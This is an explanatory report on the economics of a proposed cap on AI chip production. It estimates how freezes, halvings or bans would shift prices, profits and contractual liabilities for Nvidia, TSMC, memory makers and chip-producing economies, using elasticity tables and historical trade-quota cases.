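# What a cap on AI chip production would cost chip firms and chip-producing economies

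## What would a cap on AI chip production restrict, and whose business is it?

A cap on AI chip production is a binding limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a year, measured by number or by total computing power. An AI chip here means a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs, sold with a stack of fast memory attached. No government has adopted such a cap. The idea comes from people who want to slow or stop the development of more capable AI and who see hardware as the part of the process that governments can most easily find and count. The cost would fall first on a small number of companies and, because they are concentrated in a few places, also on whole economies, above all Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

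A production cap reduces the supply of AI chips, which pushes their prices up. A training pause, which is a halt to training more capable frontier models (the most advanced ones), pushes chip prices down by reducing demand.

### From design to data center

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs GPUs but owns no chip factories. AMD also designs GPUs, and Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into something a factory can make. All of them order their chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips. *Building the pause button*, by the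 campaign group PauseAI, listed Samsung as the only other company able to make modern AI chips, with China's SMIC catching up but losing much of its output to defects.

TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on the silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC joins processor and memory in one package, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packages into servers. Buyers rarely receive individual chips. In the Blackwell generation, for example, Nvidia linked 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into one liquid-cooled system. Most of these systems go to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

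Payments move up the supply chain from the hyperscaler, which pays Nvidia, often through the server maker. Nvidia pays TSMC for the silicon and packaging, and SK Hynix and its rivals for the memory. TSMC pays ASML for machines that it buys before the chips exist and then uses for many years. This timing affects who loses under a cap, because sales at Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix follow the number of chips made each year, while ASML's sales follow the growth of the factories. If a rule held AI chip output flat, TSMC could keep its existing lines full but would have little reason to order another machine for AI work.

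The firms that build AI and the firms that supply them also have different interests. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that when leading AI labs asked for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk was also a sales pitch.

### What people have proposed

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rule would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Training on that scale takes thousands of AI chips, so inspectors who know where the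 chips are can check how they are being used.

Article VI of the draft covers production and sets no cap by default. Factories can keep making AI chips while inspectors track each chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared data center. Production stops only at plants that inspectors cannot monitor, and it may restart once they can. Scher and colleagues argue that the effects on other products should be small, because an AI chip's large high-bandwidth memory and specialized arithmetic units make it easy to distinguish from a smartphone chip.

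The draft is stricter on chipmaking equipment than on chips. Sales of AI chips between member countries are presumed to be approved, but equipment sales have no such presumption and need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a delivery from ASML to TSMC. The reasoning is that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many more, including after its host country has left the treaty.

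Two further provisions would affect chip firms' income. Article VI, paragraph 7 says the Council may limit the world's total annual output of AI chips, while leaving room to replace aging chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". This is a true cap, though an optional one, and it is meant to keep any country from accumulating capacity that it could use to develop superintelligence quickly after withdrawing. Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of fabricating them. Customers replace working Nvidia chips largely because the next generation is better, so Article VIII could reduce sales even in years when the Council doesn't limit output.

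The notes to Article VI list a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Scher and colleagues prefer to avoid a ban because the world would lose what those chips could do outside AI research and development. Barnett (2026) keeps the same order of preference in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, which describes a regime that tracks production closely without cutting it. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. If monitoring of installed chips failed, states might have to switch them off, and the cloud companies that own them would bear the cost.

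Some supporters of a slowdown want more chips. Plan A is a 2026 proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that growth in computing power is good as long as the big powers coordinate. Monitoring alone is also cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware for verifying Plan A would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

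*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap in the strict sense. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would agree on a ceiling and give production quotas to their own manufacturers, which would need a license for anything above a set threshold. The proposal draws on OPEC's oil quotas and on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual limits on how much of each controlled drug companies may make. Governments could raise or lower the chip quotas as they learned more about the risks.

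Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes a cap of zero, which would halt the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters but leave existing chips running. David Krueger, an AI researcher, would go further and "systematically dismantle" the supply chain, closing the advanced factories and getting rid of chips already in use, with government buyouts for the owners. Under a ban on AI chips alone, TSMC could still fill its production lines with phone processors, which it couldn't do if those factories were dismantled.

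Other measures resemble production caps but don't limit how many chips firms may make. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a limit on the computation used to develop an AI system. A US Senate bill from March 2026, described in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, would restrict buyers and trade by stopping new data centers and barring exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would also restrict buyers and trade.

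The bill goes to different firms depending on where in the chain the limit bites:

| Proposal | Limit on yearly chip output | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, default | None | ASML, whose sales need consent; Nvidia, which could not freely improve its chips |
| MIRI draft, paragraph 7 | Replacement plus modest growth | Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers; ASML through lost expansion |
| Quotas (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Adjustable ceiling | Manufacturers with small quotas; chip buyers, if prices rise |
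| Moratorium (Knaan Harpaz) | Zero for training clusters | Every firm that sells AI chips or their parts; owners of existing chips may gain |
| Dismantling (Krueger) | Zero, and existing chips go too | All of these, the cloud companies, and buyers of other advanced chips |
| Senate bill | None | Data-center builders, then their suppliers |

All the strict caps would have to apply to every producer at once. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, suggested that industry leaders might voluntarily cut output by 95 percent. One reader replied that this meant asking Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that didn't join the cut would profit enormously.

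### Three reference cases

The proposals leave most of the numbers open, so we use three cases. A *freeze* holds yearly AI chip output at its present level, a *halving* cuts it to half that level, and a *ban* cuts it to zero. All three limit how many new chips are made each year. Under a freeze, the world's stock of working chips keeps growing as long as factories add more each year than wear out. Under a ban, the stock shrinks as old chips fail.

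Who a freeze hurts depends on whether it limits the number of chips or their total computing power. Suppose Nvidia releases a chip twice as fast as its last one. If the freeze limits the number of chips, Nvidia could sell as many as before and charge more for each. If it limits computing power, this might not hurt Nvidia much, but it would halve the number of chips TSMC could make for Nvidia.

MIRI's paragraph 7 could be harsher than its wording suggests, and it does not fit neatly into any of the three cases. If output has doubled every year and chips last five years, the chips now due for replacement were made when output was one thirty-second of today's. A rule that allowed only replacement would therefore cut production by 97 percent in its first year, then loosen as the larger batches aged. Actual growth and chip lifetimes will differ, but in a fast-growing industry a replacement rule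 is much closer to a ban than to a freeze.

Each case may come with or without a training pause. Without a pause, AI companies still want as many chips as before and compete for a smaller supply. A pause would reduce their demand but not eliminate it, because running existing models for customers also takes chips. A strict enough pause could reduce demand below the limit set by a freeze, in which case all of the chipmakers' losses would come from the pause.

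### Four ways to count the loss

Lost revenue is the simplest measure of the damage, but also the one that most easily overstates it. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 71.1 percent for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Out of every $100 in sales, about $29 covered the cost of the goods and $71 remained for research, overheads, tax and profit. If a cap prevents $100 in sales, Nvidia's gross profit falls by only about $71, because it no longer has to pay to make the product. Much of the other $29 is also lost revenue for TSMC, SK Hynix and the server makers, so adding up the lost revenue of all these firms counts the same dollars twice.

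Profit avoids most of that double counting. Company value, the third measure, is what investors will pay today for all the profits they expect in future. It can drop within hours of an announcement, before chip production falls, and it depends heavily on how long people think a cap will last. A drop in company value reflects the expected loss of future profits, so adding the two would count the same loss twice.

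A country's GDP counts only the value added there, which is a product's price minus the cost of bought-in inputs. When TSMC packages Korean memory with a processor designed in California, the memory counts towards South Korea's GDP and most of Nvidia's margin counts towards America's. If Nvidia loses a $100 sale, Taiwan's GDP therefore falls by much less than $100, and by even less if the factory can make something else.

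Arguments about a cap often mix these measures. To show how costly a halt has become, Knaan Harpaz cites about $20 trillion of stock-market value in companies exposed to AI, more than $500 billion of yearly hyperscaler investment, and AI's contribution of 20 to 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025. The first is company value, the second is spending by some firms and revenue for others, and the third is a share of growth in national income. Each figure may be right, but they can't be added together to get the cost of the policy.

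The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose halving production doubled the price of an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's revenue would stay the same and its production costs would fall by half, so its gross profit on every $100 of sales would rise from $71 to about $85. TSMC and SK Hynix would lose half their revenue from those chips if their own prices didn't change. The cloud companies would spend the same total and get half the hardware. The higher price per chip is a loss to the buyer and an equal gain to the seller, so it is a transfer rather than a loss to the world as a whole. Economists call the seller's gain a scarcity rent, which is extra profit earned only because supply is held below what buyers want. Users would also lose whatever the missing chips could have done for them, a real loss that wouldn't appear in any chipmaker's accounts.

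The effects of a cap should be measured against what would have happened without it, not against last year. Nvidia's revenue grew 65 percent in fiscal 2026, and in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 Nvidia (2026) reported sales 85 percent above those of a year earlier. A freeze seems to cost nothing compared with last year's accounts, but it may be very expensive compared with expected growth. If chip output would otherwise have grown by 50 percent a year, a freeze removes 58 percent of the chips that factories would have made over the next three years, and a halving removes 79 percent. If output would have grown by 10 percent a year, the same two rules remove 18 and 59 percent. The growth forecast can therefore affect the estimated loss as much as the rule does, and chip firms seeking compensation would have a strong incentive to present a high forecast.

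## Would a cap lower chipmakers' revenue or raise it?

A cap that halves the number of chips sold halves chipmakers' revenue only if the price doesn't change. If buyers want as many chips as before, they will bid up the price until some of them drop out. How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by one percent. Buyers spend more in total on the smaller supply if the elasticity is below 1, and less if it is above 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives a formal proof of this rule for spending on AI computing.

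### A halving in numbers

If the elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price, halving the supply multiplies the price by 2^(1/ε). At an elasticity of 0.5, the price quadruples and revenue doubles. At 1, the price doubles and revenue stays the same. At 2, the price rises by 41 percent and revenue falls by 29 percent.

The table starts from the same $100 of Nvidia sales as before, of which $71 is gross profit. Profit does better than revenue in each case because production costs also fall by about half.

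| Elasticity | Price of a chip | Revenue (was $100) | Gross profit (was $71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | $200 | $185.50 |
| 1 | 2 times as high | $100 | $85.50 |
| 2 | 1.41 times as high | $70.70 | $56.20 |

Under a cap, gross profit rises as long as the price elasticity of demand is below about 1.3. Between 1 and 1.3, a chip firm would report lower revenue but higher gross profit.

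A cap on every producer could raise chipmakers' revenue, much as a cartel raises profits, even if no company could gain by cutting output alone. The standard objection to the top row is that a company that could double its revenue by making half as many chips should already have done it. In the textbook model, a seller with market power raises its price until its profit margin equals one divided by the elasticity it faces. If Nvidia behaved that way, a margin of 71 percent would imply an elasticity of about 1.4, and halving its output would lower its gross profit by about 5 percent. But that is the elasticity Nvidia faces while customers can still turn to AMD or Google. A cap on every producer removes that option, so the relevant elasticity is the whole market's, which is lower.

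Today's prices also seem to be lower than the market would bear. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, Nvidia had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025. A seller that charged as much as buyers would pay wouldn't have a backlog that long. A cap might therefore lengthen the backlog first and raise prices later.

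A ban would bring revenue from new chips to zero at any elasticity, because there would be none to sell. But with the elasticity fixed at 0.5, the formula implies that cutting output by 95 percent would multiply the price by 400 and revenue by 20, and that revenue would keep growing as output approached zero. Buyers would run out of money long before that, so the elasticity must increase as the price rises. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of halving output, but a poor one for any cap close to a ban.

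Under a freeze, the result depends on how fast demand grows. If buyers would want 50 percent more chips next year at today's price and output can't rise, an elasticity of 1 implies a 50 percent higher price. Revenue then grows by 50 percent, as it would have if factories had expanded to keep the price constant, and the chipmakers save the cost of making the extra chips. At an elasticity of 2, revenue grows by only 22 percent, so it would reach a record but still be lower than without the freeze.

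### Adding a training pause

All of this assumes that the cap does not change demand, but a training pause would reduce it. The next table repeats the halving case with a pause that cuts the number of chips buyers want at any given price by a quarter or by half.

| Elasticity | Revenue, no pause | Pause removes a quarter of demand | Pause removes half of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200 | $112.50 | $50 |
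| 1 | $100 | $75 | $50 |
| 2 | $70.70 | $61.20 | $50 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain in revenue disappears once the pause removes 29 percent of demand, and the gain in gross profit at about 35 percent. At an elasticity of 1, the cap alone doesn't raise revenue, so any drop in demand from the pause lowers it. If the pause removes half of demand, buyers want exactly as many chips at the old price as the cap allows, so the price returns to that level and revenue halves, whatever the elasticity.

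How much demand a real pause would remove is unclear. IFP cites an expectation that running models for users will take up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, which leaves at least a third for training and research. If a pause removed exactly a third of the demand for new chips, halving chip production at a demand elasticity of 0.5 would lower revenue by 11 percent and still raise gross profit by about 5 percent. A pause on frontier models alone would let some of that training continue, but it would also free chips already in data centers to serve users, so cloud companies would need to buy fewer new ones.

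### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

The published estimates concern the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill use of their models. Most of these estimates come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that sell the same open-source model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't explain why one seller gets more business. They found elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on the statistical controls, and 0.55 when they did not control for the model. But a developer who leaves an expensive seller usually goes to a cheaper one, which won't help when a chip shortage raises every seller's costs. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically.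 Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, at least in the short run. Over several years it could be larger, as firms decide how much of their work to build around AI.

Later work on OpenRouter data mostly points to a weaker response:

| Source | Method | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same model compared day by day | 1.08 to 1.11 |
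| *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) | Similar test on records of individual users | Small, not statistically different from zero |
| Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* | Demand model for 20 groups of products over 27 weeks | 0.78, or 1.10 with a smaller assumed market |
| *State of AI* (2026) | Prices and use compared across models | About 0.05 to 0.07 |
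| Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | Assumed, from studies of internet services and Bitcoin | 0.2 to 0.7, tested up to 1.2 |
| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) | Simulation | 1.42 |

The last two rows are not measurements. The very low figure from *State of AI* probably understates how strongly demand responds to price, because better models cost more and attract more users. In a student thesis, Lisk had to assume how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, and changing that assumption alone moved the result from one side of 1 to the other.

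Demand for chips responds less to price than demand for tokens does, because chips are only part of the cost of producing a token. If they are half of it, doubling the chip price raises the cost of a token by 50 percent, and demand for chips responds about half as strongly as demand for tokens. But buyers can also get more from each chip by switching to smaller models, writing more efficient software or keeping old hardware longer, which makes chip demand more elastic. Corporate budgets also limit spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft canceled most of its direct licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after employees' use grew very large, and that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

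The elasticity seems more likely than not to be below 1 for the first year or so. If so, halving production without a pause would raise the industry's revenue. The evidence for this is weak, especially for longer periods. Chipmakers would probably do best soon after the cap began and worse as their customers learned to manage with less hardware.

### Who would collect the scarcity rent?

Nvidia wouldn't necessarily earn more if chip prices rose. A Stanford teaching calculator comes with the rule that the most constrained layer of the supply chain can charge the most. Those layers are currently TSMC's production lines and the memory factories. If a cap halved AI chip production, both would have spare capacity, and permission to make AI chips would be scarce instead.

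In the middle row of the first table, where the elasticity is 1, buyers pay $100 for half of Nvidia's previous output, which used to sell for $50. The additional $50 is scarcity rent. If Nvidia holds the production permits, it keeps the $50 and its gross profit rises to $85.50. If TSMC holds them, it could in principle raise its charge to Nvidia by the full $50, which would leave Nvidia with a gross profit of $35.50. Nvidia would be in the same position if governments auctioned the permits and kept the proceeds. So the same cap, with the same effect on prices, could raise Nvidia's gross profit by 20 percent or cut it by half.

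The quota system that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would give permits to manufacturers, which favors TSMC and Samsung over the firms that design chips. TSMC would have to bargain with Nvidia over the rent and probably couldn't take all of it, since customers are paying for Nvidia's designs and software. Memory makers would be in a weaker position because three of them would be competing to supply half as many chips, and they would have nothing scarce to sell unless they received permits of their own.

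Existing contracts would determine who gains in the first year. A cloud company that had already fixed the price of next year's chips would keep the extra profit from their scarcity. Owners of installed chips could also charge more to rent them out. According to Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations*, rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had rebounded by August 2026 even though token prices had declined.

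A recent American policy suggests that buyers may end up paying a government's share. The United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent surcharge. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) noted that, because supply was so tight, Nvidia might be able to raise its prices enough to cover the surcharge or more.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

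Memory chips are the best recent evidence of what happens to prices when AI companies want more than factories can make. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that worldwide revenue from flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, was about 400 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The amount of memory shipped grew by 14 percent, so the average price for the same amount of storage must have risen to about 4.4 times its old level.

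Revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, also rose, exceeding $192 billion in that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), citing figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported that this was nearly five times as much as a year earlier, mainly because of higher prices. Since output grew so little, most of the extra revenue must have been profit, and Counterpoint expected the main producers to set another earnings record in the following quarter.

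Revenue from DDR, the ordinary memory used in servers and PCs, grew by 500 percent over the year, while revenue from HBM, the memory in AI chips, nearly doubled. Counterpoint attributes the growth in DDR to AI agents, which also need many conventional processors that use ordinary memory. HBM and ordinary memory share factory capacity, so a shortage of one spreads to the other.

Cloud companies paid most of the higher cost of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending grew by another 50 percent. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9 percent in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales forecasts, so the rise in memory's share is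 more believable than its estimated size. Makers of consumer electronics were finding it increasingly hard to absorb the higher costs.

Contracts slowed the rise. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reported that long-term agreements put a ceiling on the price of about half of all DRAM purchases. TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026. Industry sources cited by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. The two forecasts conflict if those sources meant total output, but they may have meant only the supply left for customers outside the cloud industry.

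The memory shortage is an imperfect model for a cap, for two reasons. First, prices rose because demand grew much faster than factories could expand, not because supply fell, so the price rise is weak evidence about the elasticity of demand. Second, memory makers profited because AI companies wanted more memory than they could produce, whereas a cap on AI chips would reduce orders for HBM, free factory space for ordinary memory and push its price down. Even if halving AI chip production made Nvidia richer, it could end the best years that SK Hynix and Samsung have had.

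### TSMC's caution as an unplanned cap

TSMC has also limited the supply of AI chips without any government requiring it to. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the current shortage to the company's capital expenditure, which jumped in 2021 and then stayed roughly flat, falling slightly in both 2023 and 2024 as cloud companies began spending heavily on AI. TSMC raised its capital expenditure to $41 billion in 2025 and planned $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so most of that money won't add chips until 2028 and 2029.

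TSMC has good reasons to be careful about adding capacity. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its buildings and machines, and those costs don't fall when orders do. TSMC bears the loss if it builds too much, while the cloud companies lose sales if it builds too little.

Output kept growing, but more slowly than demand. By late 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometer process, which is used to make many of the newest AI chips, was three times capacity. IFP cites reports that some customers were offering double the usual price. TSMC raised its prices and stayed very profitable. Nvidia also gained, because it kept its high margins and sold every chip it could get made.

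During the shortage, TSMC's factories were full, and it could spread their cost over as many wafers as they could produce. If the law halved AI chip production, the lines that make those chips would be half empty unless phone and PC makers took the space. The table's assumption that costs fall by half therefore works for Nvidia, which pays for each wafer it orders, but not for TSMC. Buyers who couldn't expect relief in 2028 would also have more reason to redesign their software instead of waiting in the queue.

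### Japanese cars, 1981

In May 1981, under pressure from Washington, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, about 8 percent fewer than in 1980. Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, later estimated that the limit had added roughly $1,000 to the price of a Japanese car and about $400 to the price of an American one. Most Japanese cars then sold for well under $10,000, so if the estimate is right, the higher price more than made up for the lost sales. A recession was also holding down car sales, and economists disagree about how much the limit mattered in its first years.

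Japan's trade ministry divided the export quota among the carmakers according to their past sales, which let Toyota, Nissan and Honda keep much of the rent. The US Treasury collected nothing, though a tariff that reduced imports equally would have raised revenue. American carmakers, which faced no limit, could raise their prices and sell more cars.

The limit applied to the number of cars, so Japanese firms shipped better ones. The trade economist Robert Feenstra attributed about two-thirds of the first-year price increase to larger and better-equipped models. Chip firms respond to scarcity in the same way. According to IFP, Nvidia moved production capacity from the older H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips in March 2026. A cap on the number of AI chips would strengthen the incentive to favor better chips, while a cap on total computing power would largely remove it.

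The comparison is weakest on buyers' alternatives. An American who couldn't get a Toyota could buy a Ford, and Honda and Nissan soon opened factories in Ohio and Tennessee whose cars didn't count as exports. A worldwide cap on AI chips would leave buyers with fewer alternatives, so it would probably raise prices more.

### Memory chips, 1986

The US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986 controlled chip prices. Memory prices had collapsed in 1985, and most American producers had left the DRAM business, accusing Japanese firms of selling below cost. Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from its production costs, and Japan agreed to prevent sales below cost in other countries as well. Chips were still being sold cheaply through third countries, so Japan's trade ministry told its companies in early 1987 to cut production.

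Memory prices normally fall every year, but they rose, and by 1988 American computer makers were complaining of shortages. The Japanese producers, which had been losing money, made large profits. An agreement that the US government had negotiated to protect American chipmakers thus enriched their main competitors at the expense of American companies that bought memory.

The agreement wasn't the only cause of the higher prices. Demand for computers recovered strongly in 1987 and 1988, while chipmakers were having trouble switching to a new generation of chips. The agreement also set minimum prices and left output to the Japanese ministry's guidance, whereas an AI chip cap would fix output and let the price adjust.

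High prices also helped Samsung, which was just entering the DRAM business and which the agreement did not cover. It used its 1988 profits to expand, and within a few years it was the world's largest DRAM producer. The nearest equivalent today is China's SMIC. If China stayed outside a cap, prices two or four times as high would make many of SMIC's chips worth selling despite its high defect rate. The same high prices that gave firms inside the cap their scarcity rent would help fund SMIC's expansion, and SMIC could eventually replace them.

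## How much could Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix lose?

If prices stay constant, a company's lost revenue under a cap depends on how much of its business comes from AI chips. That share ranges from more than nine-tenths at Nvidia to perhaps a seventh at SK Hynix. Lost profit also depends on how much the company can cut its costs when it sells less. The figures below don't account for higher chip prices, which would offset some of these losses.

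### Nvidia

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Nvidia would lose nearly all of this data center revenue if it sold no AI chips, because although the figure includes networking equipment and ordinary processors, customers buy most of these to use with AI chips. The rest of the company brought in about $8.2 billion (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

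Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8 percent in the quarter, spent $9.2 billion on research and overheads, and earned operating income of $77.5 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. It owns no factories, so in principle its production costs fall with its sales. Losing half of its data-center sales would reduce revenue by $53.8 billion a quarter, or 46 percent, and save about $13.6 billion in production costs. Operating income would fall by 52 percent. After a ban, the remaining business would earn about $6 billion of gross profit a quarter at the same margin. That wouldn't cover the present research budget, so Nvidia would lose money until it became a much smaller company.

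The losses are far larger when measured against Nvidia's plans. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reported a revenue forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter and growth of about 75 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. With the three quarters already reported, these forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion this fiscal year and $740 billion in the next.

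### What Nvidia has already promised to buy

Nvidia has given up some of the flexibility of a company without factories by promising to buy parts years ahead. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* put its supply commitments at $279 billion in July 2026, up from $119 billion three months earlier, and attributed the increase mainly to memory. These commitments had reached $390 billion by October 25. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put all of Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

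Nvidia has not yet filed the quarterly report that should contain the details of the $390 billion. It missed the December 4 deadline because of problems with its internal financial controls (Combs, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*, 2026), and it told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessments of those controls (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses*, 2026). For now, the total comes from Nvidia's own announcement, and the latest public breakdown by year is from July.

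In July, Nvidia expected to pay $267 billion of the $279 billion by the end of January 2029. If the same proportion of the October total falls due by then, Nvidia has promised its suppliers about $165 billion a year. Its production costs are now about $117 billion a year. Even a freeze, which would keep sales at their present level, could leave Nvidia with almost $50 billion a year of parts and factory capacity it couldn't use. Under a halving, the surplus would be about $100 billion a year. These estimates are too high if the newest contracts run longer than the July ones, which is quite possible for memory.

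Nvidia has not published the contracts that would determine who is liable. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, generally excuses a seller that can't deliver because it is obeying a government regulation. If the seller can still make part of the order, it must divide its output fairly among its customers. Suppliers in Asia may have agreed to other rules, but TSMC probably wouldn't owe Nvidia damages for AI chips it was no longer allowed to make, and Nvidia wouldn't have to pay for chips that never arrived. Nvidia could find it harder to recover money it had paid in advance.

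Memory is a bigger problem for Nvidia because a cap on AI chips wouldn't make memory illegal, so SK Hynix could still deliver it and demand payment. Nvidia could argue that the cap had destroyed the purpose of the contract, but American courts rarely accept that argument when the buyer can resell the goods. Nvidia might resell ordinary memory at a profit during a shortage, but it would have much more trouble reselling HBM, which few products other than AI chips use.

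Nvidia's customers wouldn't have to pay for chips it couldn't supply, so a ban could leave Nvidia owing its suppliers money while its own sales had nearly stopped. In July it held $56.6 billion in cash and securities, about a seventh of its October supply commitments. The suppliers would have good reason to accept less than they were owed, since they would get even less if Nvidia went bankrupt.

Some of these commitments exist because suppliers wouldn't otherwise risk expanding. For example, Nvidia has signed agreements that support new capacity at Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to make substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. If a cap released Nvidia from such agreements, the suppliers and their lenders would bear the cost of the unused factories.

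Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of the costs of a data-center campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will rent space under 20-year leases. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings become ready, beginning around fiscal 2029. A ban before then might prevent much of it from taking effect, while a later ban could leave Nvidia responsible for the leases if OpenAI stopped paying.

### TSMC and the cost of an idle factory

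TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41 percent more than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 58.7 percent. High-performance computing supplied 68 percent of revenue and smartphones 21 percent (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). The computing category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, so 68 percent is an upper limit on the share from AI chips.

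A better estimate starts from TSMC's statement to investors in January 2026 that AI chips had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. If the share was 18 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and has since grown in line with Nvidia's data-center sales, it would now be about 27 percent. We use 30 percent to allow for networking chips and other processors that customers buy only with AI chips. At the latest rate, TSMC's AI business would then bring in about $56 billion a year.

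Losing 30 percent of revenue would reduce TSMC's profit by more than 30 percent, because many of a foundry's costs don't fall when orders do. TSMC spreads the cost of most machines over about five years, so a $200 million lithography machine adds $40 million a year in depreciation even if it sits idle. Spending on engineers' salaries and cleanroom power wouldn't fall much either.

Out of every $100 in revenue, TSMC now spends $33.60 on manufacturing and $7.70 on research and overheads. The next table assumes that $20 of the manufacturing cost and all of the research and overheads are fixed, and that no other customer uses the idle production lines.

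| Per $100 of present revenue | Now | Halving | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $85 | $70 |
| Costs that fall with output | $13.60 | $11.60 | $9.50 |
| Fixed costs | $27.70 | $27.70 | $27.70 |
| Operating profit | $58.70 | $45.70 | $32.80 |

TSMC's operating profit would fall about one and a half times as fast as its revenue, by 22 percent if AI chip production were halved and 44 percent if it were banned. TSMC would still be very profitable. On these assumptions, it would have to lose about two-thirds of its revenue before making an operating loss. A foundry with thin margins would be in much more danger of making one.

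TSMC's fixed costs are also about to rise. It has raised its planned 2026 spending on new factories and equipment to $60–64 billion, and it has nearly 20 factories under construction. If the whole amount went into machines with a five-year life, depreciation would rise by about $12 billion a year. A cap that began in 2028 would reduce TSMC's profit more than the same cap today, because many of these factories would be finished by then and would have fewer chips to make.

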